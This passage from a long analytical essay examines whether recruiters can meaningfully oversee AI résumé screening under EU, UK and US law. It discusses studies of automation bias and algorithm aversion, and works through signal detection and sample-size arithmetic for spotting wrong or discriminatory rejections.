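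The provider of such a system is legally responsible for it but depends on the model's developer for technical information. If the developer keeps that information secret, the provider may be unable to explain the scores to the employer, leaving the recruiter with less epistemic access than Article 14 assumes. The paper leaves empirical evaluation of the questions to future work, so they are a sensible way to prepare but not evidence that oversight will succeed. They also focus on the provider's duties, so an employer would need further questions about its own recruiters under Article 26.

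### When the duties start

These duties on high-risk recruitment systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons include delays in producing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

A system put on the market before 2 December 2027 will fall under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer that uses an old, unchanged résumé ranker may never have to comply with Article 26(2). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption may matter less for products built on language models if their providers change them often enough.

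The Omnibus also weakened the duty of AI literacy, which has applied to all AI systems, whatever their risk, since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Union said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller ones.

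The literacy duty is still binding, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as an obligation of means, which requires an effort but not a result. An employer that offers its recruiters no help with AI would probably breach it, while one that runs a short course from which nobody learns anything might not. The Omnibus did not change the stronger training requirement in Article 26(2), but until December 2027 only the literacy duty is in force.

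Technical standards should eventually make Article 14 more precise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers show that they comply. The standard on quality management is ahead of the one on oversight. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The oversight standard was still a draft in August, when Germany's standards body, DIN, published it as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN's consultation on the draft closed on 7 October.

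The draft's table of contents is more specific than the Act. It lists clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on "overload and conflict", and on testing for automation bias as well as raising awareness of it. Those clauses could do more for self-control than Article 14(4)(b) does. But DIN says the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may contain little about how employers should organise recruiters' work.

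The final version could arrive quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the consultation went well. They would then address any comments in the next version. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could settle what "support" means.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

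The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and already covers recruitment software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

The rule against fully automated decisions has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need fully automated shortlisting. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A person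 with the authority and ability to change the decision must then review all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds.

Software could therefore lawfully decide that the nurse loses her place, and a human would review the decision only if she complained. Being able to complain gives her some protection, but she would first have to learn that the decision was automated and suspect that it was wrong.

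Under the same guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, which amounts to requiring causal power and epistemic access. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

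In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The burden of proof fell on Uber, and the court held that it had not shown that staff involvement was much more than symbolic. The decisions therefore counted as automated.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores that people use to make decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts and sells them to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she complained about her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

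The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank might not be able to explain a score it had not calculated.

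The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning seems to apply to hiring. Suppose the recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 ranked applications gets the scores from another company. A court could well find that this company made an automated decision about each of the other 380 applicants. Zhao and Wei's review of recruitment systems draws a related distinction between automated intermediate decisions and cases in which a person makes the final decision.

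The ruling does not define "strongly". A court could not settle its meaning from the recruiter's rate of agreement with the ranking alone, just as an employer cannot judge her oversight by counting overrides.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The more an employer relies on a score, the harder it is to argue that its recruiter was meaningfully involved.

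The new rules, in force since February 2026, also make automated decisions easier to justify. An employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. But it must tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about which cases count. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the fullest explanation in its guidance on AI, which predates the Act and has been under review since the Act passed. Under the guidance, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take additional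 factors into account. Weighing a recommendation takes a little more than authority and competence, because a recruiter who has both may still be too tired to do it.

### California, New York City and Colorado

California has two sets of rules that treat human involvement differently. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have applied anti-discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one. These regulations still apply when a recruiter is involved, but they set no standard for her oversight.

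The state's privacy regulations cover only technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must do three things:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
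- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This definition is the clearest in any of these laws. It covers epistemic access and causal power, and it partly covers self-control, since the recruiter must analyse the information and not merely be able to. It would exclude a recruiter who clicked "approve" without reading the information, however well trained she was.

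Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. They have to notify people before using it, give them access to information about how it was used and usually let them opt out. A business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. It also need not offer one in hiring if it uses the technology only to assess how well people would do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

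New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires notice to candidates and an annual bias audit for hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

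This scope test does not measure the quality of oversight. If an employer gives the tool's score 30% of the weight and the recruiter's impression 40%, the tool may fall outside the law even if the recruiter knows nothing about the tool and forms her impression after seeing the score. The law also lets employers judge for themselves how much weight they give the score. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because some might legitimately have decided that the law did not apply to them.

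Colorado passed a broad law on AI in high-stakes decisions in 2024, but its main duties never took effect. The legislature first postponed them to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions such as hiring, so it can still apply when a recruiter makes the final choice. Rejected applicants can ask for meaningful human review, but employers have to provide it only to the extent commercially reasonable. As with the GDPR's right to human intervention, the review may come only after the harm has happened.

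### Why some rules reward nominal review

When a law applies only if no human is involved, an employer can escape its duties by adding a human. Applicants might benefit if that person did the job properly, but a nominal reviewer is much cheaper. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and pays someone to spend ten seconds approving each recommendation. That takes about 28 hours, which may well cost less than sending notices, handling opt-outs and answering requests for information.

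Such a reviewer would not meet California's definition or the European guidelines, but this would be hard to detect, because the employer's records would show a name and a time for each decision whether or not the reviewer had thought about it. Applicants who aren't told that a decision was automated have little reason to complain, so regulators may never investigate, and a strict definition of involvement has little effect if nobody checks whether employers meet it.

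A threshold is defensible because, without one, a law might impose the same duties on a recruiter who glances at a score and on a company that lets software reject thousands of people. Lighter duties can also give employers a reason to invest in real review, but only if employers have to prove that the review was real, as the Amsterdam court required of Uber.

The AI Act mostly avoids the problem. Its duties depend on what the system is for, so adding a recruiter does not remove them. Article 6(3) makes a partial exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow preparatory task. However, the exception never applies to systems that profile people, and software that scores or ranks applicants almost certainly profiles them.

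### The missing condition

The table compares the main texts with the four conditions.

| Text | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Override, reverse, stop | Understand, monitor, interpret | Awareness of automation bias | None |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Authority | Competence, training | Possibly "support" | Possibly "support" |
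| EU guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Authority to change the decision | Competence, all relevant data | Only in ruling out token review | None |
| ICO guidance | Authority to disagree | Competence, all available data | Weighing the recommendation | None |
| California privacy regulations | Authority to change the decision | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Actual review and analysis | None |
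| New York City, Local Law 144 | None | None | None | None |

Under Article 14(2) of the AI Act, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues mean by fitting intentions. But the Act does not require the overseer to share that aim, so a recruiter who cares only about filling a vacancy quickly could meet every legal test of competence and authority.

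Lawmakers have good reasons to leave intentions out. An inspector can check whether a recruiter has permission to change a ranking, but not whether she wants the ranking to be fair, so a legal duty to have the right aims might just produce signed declarations. Discrimination law also already covers some of the worst cases without a separate rule on the overseer's motives. For example, an employer can be liable if its recruiter overrides the software to keep out people of colour.

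Discrimination law is much less useful against indifference. The recruiter who leaves the nurse in 41st place to finish by noon may not be discriminating against anyone, and may have all the power and knowledge that the law requires. An organisation's targets can encourage such indifference, as happened in Robodebt.

Lawmakers can address incentives without knowing what an overseer is thinking, and the EU has done so for other roles. Under the GDPR, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, or give the officer other tasks that create a conflict of interest. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people who oversee automated systems at companies such as Uber. The company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing that work, which includes overriding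 automated decisions.

The case for similar rules in recruitment seems stronger than the case against. A ban on penalising recruiters for justified overrides would be fairly easy to enforce, and regulators could also ask whether an employer pays or ranks its recruiters by speed alone. Both measures would make it less risky for a recruiter to override an unfair rejection, though neither would make her care about it. The Commission could partly achieve this without a new law by stating in its guidelines on Article 26 that "necessary support" includes protection for recruiters who disagree with the software.

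## Whether recruiters can change the outcome

Laws that call for causal power mostly require authority, meaning the right to change the decision. Recruiters who use decision-support tools usually have that right. But their power to change what happens to an applicant also depends on whether they can override the software in practice, which takes time, skill and an employer that tolerates overrides, and on how much they control which applicants and what information reach them. The recruiter may be allowed to invite the nurse in 41st place but have no time to read that far down the list. Or the software may forward only the top 20 applicants, so the recruiter never learns that the nurse applied.

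### How much control recruiters think they have

The interviews by Surati and colleagues show in detail how recruiters see their own power. The researchers wrote to 560 people who worked in hiring and used generative AI. Nineteen took part, and three more joined through acquaintances and referrals. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers encouraged participants to reconstruct their most recent hire rather than talk about hiring in general.

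Most participants were sure they made the decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" A director of recruitment with 27 years of experience said his company did not use AI for any real hiring decisions. Participants tended to describe the AI as doing low-level work, such as filtering applications or offering a helpful tip.

Their descriptions of their daily work fit this less well. The recruiter who called her screening tool "basically like a filter" trusted it enough not to feel she had to double-check whom it filtered out. The senior recruiter whose AI agent approves about 15% of candidates said she could "almost blindly" move those candidates on to an interview because they had passed the bot. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to.

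On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person is responsible for an outcome partly because she had the power to change it, so the recruiter can't infer that power from her responsibility. Her instructions to the agent give her some power, but they can't correct a mistake about a particular candidate unless someone notices it. Her trust in the 15% is the smaller worry, because an unsuitable candidate among them still has to get through an interview. If nobody looks at the other 85%, a suitable candidate among them has no second chance.

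### How AI shapes decisions in advance

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. Recruiters use it to draft job requirements, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise what candidates said. A recruiter who then chooses between two candidates is making a real decision, but may never have examined the criteria or evidence behind it.

The director who said AI made no real decisions gave the clearest example of what can go wrong. His team used an AI-generated rubric that nobody had reviewed. Item seven, partway down the list, should not have been there, but the recruiters did not notice it. Afterwards they asked him whether they should have asked candidates about it. According to Surati and colleagues, the team ranked candidates inappropriately as a result.

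An error like this is harder to override than a bad score. It affects every candidate's assessment, so no single result looks odd. Anyone could have deleted item seven in seconds before the interviews, but afterwards the team would have had to rescore everyone.

Summaries raise a similar problem for hiring managers. One recruiter has an AI tool summarise each candidate's answers and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. A full transcript exists, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read it. The manager therefore usually makes the final decision having seen only the summary of the interview. The study did not compare summaries with transcripts, so it does not show how often the summaries are misleading.

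Even when people make every hiring decision, AI can change who gets hired just by changing the information they have, and the change may be for the better. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. According to Zhao and Wei, they were also more likely to start the job and to stay in it over the short period measured. Recruiters had the same authority in both groups, so the difference came from the information the interviews gave them.

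### Pressure to use AI and the loss of skill

Recruiters who make decisions about candidates do not always choose whether to use AI. One participant said using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for the following year, and that a leader had assigned each of them to look for more ways to use it. Another said the company was asking them to use it. Some felt pressure from competitors. One director said of companies, "If you're not using it, you're gonna die." Others felt pressure from colleagues who filled jobs faster.

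Under the EU's AI Act, overseers should be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system. A recruiter whose annual objectives reward AI use has a reason not to make that choice, even if the software allows it.

Practical power can also weaken more slowly, as recruiters lose skill. To override a summary or a score, a recruiter must be able to do the work without it, and several participants had become reluctant to do so or unsure that they could. One chief executive said of résumés that she was "not going to read that", because it was like reading a book. A recruiter for technical jobs, who uses ChatGPT to generate screening questions, said that she was "just reading from a prompter" and that proper training would teach her much more. A recruiter with one year of experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared she couldn't do her job without it. When the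 researchers asked her which tasks should never go to AI, she couldn't think of any.

Some participants also learned new skills from AI. One learned to write Excel formulas by having ChatGPT explain them, and another used it to understand the technologies in the jobs she was filling. AI can also correct a recruiter's judgement. The chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team knew the person. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well on take-home tests.

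The study relies on recruiters' own accounts of their work and has no measurements to check them against. It did not test anyone's skills before and after they started using AI, so "deskilling" here means that recruiters noticed or feared a loss of skill. Participants were recalling past events, and three of them withheld details because of company policy. All of them worked in the United States, and only 3.4% of the people first contacted took part, so the sample is too small and selective to show how common these experiences are. Still, people who want to look conscientious would probably overstate how carefully they check AI, so the admissions of blind trust are more believable than the claims of control.

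### Applicants who never reach a recruiter

In Britain, the ICO gathered evidence on the same gap from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026). Most of the employers thought they were using their tools for decision support, but the regulator concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about at least some applicants.

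The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates themselves, but that managers often seemed unlikely to look at the low scorers. In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores and can open every candidate's answers, but he reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. Some applicants can therefore get meaningful human involvement while others in the same process do not.

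The ICO also says that people who help to design or configure a scoring model are not meaningfully involved in its later recommendations, because they do that work long before anyone applies.

The employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, which did not audit them, so the findings do not show what share of British employers have the problem. Volunteers might be more careful than other employers. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals reported fully automating rejections.

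Large numbers of applications explain much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* cites a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places on its graduate and apprentice schemes. The ICO found that efficiency and human involvement conflicted most noticeably when employers were rejecting people. This is to be expected, because most applications are rejected and reading those carefully would use up the time the tool saves.

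Recruiters sometimes don't consider candidates they are free to choose. In one of the field experiments by Aka and colleagues, many applicants skipped the AI interview. Recruiters still received their applications and could shortlist anyone, but they did not consider these applicants. They had thousands of applications for 35 places on the shortlist, so they needed a shortcut and used the AI interview as one.

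The largest dataset on this kind of screening comes from pymetrics, whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The average position had 2,404 applications, and the software did not recommend 41.8% of them, so a recruiter was unlikely to consider roughly 1,000 people per position. Even reading the other 1,400 applications, at two minutes each, would take a recruiter more than a working week.

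Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as a rejection, but they did not observe employers' final decisions. The assumption is reasonable for applicant pools of this size but weaker for small ones. They cite earlier research in which employers with fewer applications shortlisted people from the bottom half of the ranking 18% to 31% of the time.

The study also found harm that recruiters could not see from the applications that reached them. In about 11% of the positions with enough data, the software recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most recommended group, a gap that US regulators treat as a sign of possible discrimination. A recruiter who treated everyone on the recommended list fairly would still be choosing from a skewed list. An error can also affect a person's applications to several employers, because pymetrics stored game results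 and reused them for applications over the next 330 days. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce.

### What perfect review would miss

An invented example shows how far this limits even an excellent recruiter. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. The tool forwards 150 applications, including 70 from suitable people.

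| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded to the recruiter | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Rejected by the tool | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| All applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The recruiter reads all 150 applications, correctly removing the 80 unsuitable people and keeping the 70 suitable ones. An employer that checked her decisions would find her 100% accurate. But 30 of the 100 suitable applicants have lost their chance because their applications were not among the 150 she read.

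The recruiter could look for suitable applicants among the rejections. About 3.5% of the 850 rejected applicants are suitable, so if she reads 100 of their applications at random, she should expect to find three or four. She has only about a 2% chance of finding none. At two minutes each, this takes a little over three hours, whereas reading all 850 would take about 28.

A sample like this can show that the tool makes mistakes, but it gives only a rough idea of how many. If she found three suitable people, the true number among the 850 could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to about 70. Checking the sample also helps only the few suitable people who happen to be in it. She could help more people by finding out why the tool rejected those few. If two of the three had career breaks, she could search the remaining rejections for other people with career breaks, or ask the provider to fix the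 scoring. But she can do this only if her employer lets her open rejected applications and reinstate applicants before it fills the job.

The 30 lost applicants do not prove that the employer should drop the tool. A recruiter with time for only 150 applications would see about 15 suitable people by picking at random, compared with 70 by using the tool. But human review of the tool's output still misses the errors that matter most to the people it rejected.

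Recruiters seem to know that such errors happen. In a 2026 survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*.

### Whether more discretion helps

Giving recruiters more freedom to depart from the software would help applicants only if recruiters used it well. Some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed were using the freedom they already had in doubtful ways. Because so many applicants now polish their résumés with AI, these recruiters relied on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks". One treated bold type in a résumé as a "yellow flag". Another admitted that this left "so much room for bias".

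The classic study of discretion, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), examined 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings and were encouraged to use them, but could hire whomever they preferred. Because the test removed nobody from the pool, these managers had far more causal power than recruiters who see only the applicants forwarded to them.

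The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could estimate its effect. The test made new workers stay about 25% longer. Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire, but it mattered to these firms because they gave new workers several weeks of paid training, and half of those who left did so within about 99 days.

The researchers then counted "exceptions", pairs of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They divided the number of exceptions in each applicant pool by the largest number possible for that pool. Suppose two greens, a yellow and a red apply for one job. Hiring the red would pass over three better-rated people, the maximum, while hiring the yellow would pass over two, so the exception rate would be two-thirds. The average rate across nearly 3,700 pools was 22%. This measures how far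 managers departed from the ratings, and it doesn't mean that they overrode the test in 22% of their hires.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires' stays were about 6% shorter, even compared with those of people hired by other managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test's benefits were also smaller where exceptions were more common. It lengthened stays by about 25% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

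Hoffman and colleagues tested whether managers made exceptions for good reasons that the ratings missed, such as an unusually weak group of greens. They looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. If the exceptions had been wise, the people hired first should have stayed longer. But passed-over greens and yellows stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but only by 4%, and that estimate is imprecise. Managers didn't seem to be trading length of stay for productivity either, since workers hired by managers who made more exceptions produced no more per hour.

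The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. However, the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that discretion may be more valuable in skilled and complex jobs. Their findings justify doubt about frequent overrides in routine hiring, but they don't show that an experienced recruiter should defer to a score when choosing a ward nurse.

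More recent evidence from skilled work is mixed. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) compared an organisation's screening of applicants for teaching jobs by people alone, by people assisted by OpenAI's GPT-4 and by GPT-4 alone. Screening by GPT-4 alone raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 26%. AI assistance improved neither results nor productivity. The researchers found that evaluators systematically disregarded the AI's recommendations because they thought it couldn't recognise a good teacher.

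The evaluators had the power to override the algorithm, and on average they used it to discard useful advice, which is algorithm aversion. This is strong evidence against assuming that a human reviewer improves AI screening. It doesn't show that every override was wrong, and a higher success rate among the people an employer selects doesn't show how many suitable people the employer rejected.

Aka and colleagues found that recruiters' discretion worked better under different conditions. In their other experiment, all the candidates had completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. Each recruiter had at most 266 candidates, few enough to consider every application in detail. Recruiters with the reports chose people whose automated résumé scores were 5.6 points lower on average, so they departed further from one of the scores they saw. Yet the people they chose did better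 in the final human interview than those chosen by recruiters who had only the résumé and its score. The experiment had only 140 finalists and focused on junior technical jobs, which limits how far the result generalises.

These recruiters had time to consider everyone and a reason to doubt the résumé score. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, many exceptions seem to have rested on bias or mistaken hunches. A mathematical model in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) helps explain the difference. In the model, an algorithm screens applicants and a manager chooses among those who remain, each using an imperfect estimate of how good a candidate is. If the accuracy of each estimate stays the same, the average quality of hires falls as the estimates become more alike, because the manager's judgement increasingly repeats what the algorithm has already measured. A recruiter who rereads the same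 résumé for the same keywords therefore adds little, even if she is good at it. She adds more if she knows something relevant that the software doesn't take into account, such as how three years of caring for a parent would affect a nurse's work on a ward.

Few studies have measured how often recruiters override current AI tools and whether those overrides are right. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* provides some evidence from a working platform in Denmark. A randomised trial registered as *AI Integration in Hiring*, due to run until May 2027, will record the scores that human and AI evaluators give to applications at the same stage, and the quality of the resulting employees. Until there is more evidence of this kind, employers have good reason to let recruiters reopen rejections but cannot safely assume that they will choose the right ones.

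## Whether recruiters can tell when the system is wrong

A recruiter who is free to reopen any rejection still has to work out which rejections were mistakes. This is hard because a wrong score looks just like a right one. If the software ranks 60 nurses and puts one of the best in 41st place, the recruiter can't tell from the rank alone that it is wrong.

### What a recruiter needs to know

A recruiter first needs to know what the score predicts. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), based on audits of software providers between August 2023 and May 2024, describes tools that predicted different things. Some scored the skills in a written application. Others predicted how interested a candidate was in the vacancy, or how likely the candidate was to get through the recruiter's selection process. That last score predicts what recruiters will do, so anyone who reads it as a prediction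 of how well the applicant would do the job is treating recruiters' existing preferences as evidence of merit.

She also needs to know how often the score is wrong. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, she should expect about one mistake in every 20 applications. If she thinks she has found ten in 20, she has probably made some mistakes herself. Most of the providers in the audits tested their tools' accuracy before launch and repeated the tests afterwards. One had not done a planned test and relied on its tool being "at least better than random", which a tool could meet by picking the better of two applicants 51% of the time. The ICO accepted this only because the tool gave indicative grades in a few limited areas, and the managers who used it had training that made this clear.

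A recruiter who knows the system's error rates still needs evidence of an applicant's merits, apart from the score, to tell whether the system is wrong about that applicant. A technical recruiter interviewed by Li and colleagues searched for people with Python experience for a web development job. The top match listed Python, but she saw from the résumé that it was one of several programming languages the candidate had used and had never been the focus of their work. She could spot the mismatch because she had the full résumé and understood the job.

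Finally, she needs to know how the tool's results differ between groups of applicants, which she cannot learn by reading applications one at a time.

Overseers can miss relevant evidence even when it is on the screen. Gaube and colleagues list several reasons: poor interfaces, too little time to look, and lapses in attention, motivation or training.

### Wrong outputs and unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that overseers may have to detect both inaccurate and unfair outputs. The two often overlap. Software that undervalues candidates with career breaks misjudges the nurse, and if more women than men take such breaks, it also puts women at a disadvantage.

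An output can be wrong without being biased against any group. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* (July 2026) reports tests in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. At least one of those scores must have been wrong, but such errors might affect all groups equally. The two platforms tested also scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones, even though the AI-written ones lacked obvious information.

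A tool can also pass an accuracy test and still produce unfair outputs. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* gives the example of a tool trained on a company's previous successful hires for a role, all men in their mid to late forties. If the provider checks the tool against that hiring history, it will look accurate because it reproduces the company's past decisions.

A recruiter can in principle find out whether an output is wrong by learning more about the applicant. To judge whether it is unfair, she also needs a standard of fairness, and standards can conflict. Suppose 40% of applicants in one group are qualified and 20% in another. A tool that selects exactly the qualified people will select the groups at different rates, so equalizing the rates would mean rejecting some qualified applicants or selecting some unqualified ones. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias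 Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites a theorem that common measures of fairness cannot all hold at once. An employer therefore has to choose a standard before it can expect recruiters to notice when an output violates it.

### Error-spotting as signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how people pick out a faint signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from background noise. Langer and colleagues apply it to human oversight. The signal is a wrong recommendation, and each of the recruiter's decisions has one of four results.

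| | Recruiter overrides | Recruiter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Recommendation is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

How often each result occurs depends on the recruiter's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, and her threshold, which is how suspicious she has to be before she overrides one. She can lower her threshold just by deciding to trust the software less, but she needs better information or more skill to become more sensitive.

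Suppose a recruiter reviews 400 recommendations to invite or reject an applicant, and 20 of them are wrong. She catches 60% of the wrong recommendations but also overturns 20% of the correct ones. She corrects 12 errors (60% of 20) and introduces 76 new ones (20% of 380), so only 14% of her overrides are right. If she had approved every recommendation, 20 decisions would have been wrong. After her review, 84 are wrong, including the 8 errors she missed and the 76 she introduced.

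This happens because sound recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces many mistaken overrides. If the software were worse and 100 of the 400 recommendations were wrong, the same recruiter would make 60 corrections and 60 mistaken overrides, so a larger share of her overrides would be correct. This supports Green's argument that oversight gets harder as systems improve.

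The theory also predicts what would happen if her threshold or her sensitivity changed. In its standard form, the suspicion that sound recommendations arouse follows one bell curve, and the suspicion that wrong ones arouse follows another of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For this recruiter, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. The table compares her with four other recruiters who review the same 400 recommendations.

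| Recruiter | Errors caught | Sound advice overturned | Corrections | Mistaken overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Original recruiter | 60% | 20% | 12 | 76 | 84 |
| Same sensitivity, lower threshold | 80% | 40% | 16 | 152 | 156 |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | 40% | 9% | 8 | 34 | 46 |
| Twice the sensitivity | 60% | 2.6% | 12 | 10 | 18 |

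If an employer required recruiters to catch eight out of ten errors, only the recruiter who makes 152 mistaken overrides would pass, so the employer has to measure mistaken overrides as well. If missed errors and mistaken overrides matter equally, a recruiter with the original level of sensitivity should override almost nothing. Only the recruiter with twice that sensitivity does better than the software, and by only two decisions.

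But the two kinds of mistake often do not matter equally. If all 76 mistaken overrides were invitations to unsuitable people, the employer would hold 76 unnecessary interviews to give 12 suitable people a chance. Some employers might accept that, especially for jobs that are hard to fill. If the 76 were rejections of suitable people, the review would do serious harm. It therefore makes sense for recruiters to reopen a rejection on weaker suspicion than they would need to overturn an invitation.

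### Why one application rarely reveals discrimination

Suppose two groups of applicants are equally well qualified, and a tool recommends 30% of one group and 21% of the other. The lower rate is 70% of the higher one, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule that US regulators use.

The tool rejects 79 of every 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group. At the other group's rate it would have rejected 70, so the difference in rates accounts for about nine of the rejections. A recruiter who reads all 79 applications may have no way to tell which nine, because most applications have some weakness that could explain a low score.

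The employer can detect the gap by comparing the groups, but only if it has enough applicants. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of reporting one where none exists. An approximate formula gives the number of applicants needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.21 × 0.79) ÷ (0.30 − 0.21)² ≈ 364

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the two selection rates vary by luck, and the last bracket is the size of the gap. The employer needs about 364 applicants per group, or 728 in total. With only 50 per group, its chance of detecting the gap falls to about 18%. If the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of the applicants, the employer needs about 1,830 applicants in total.

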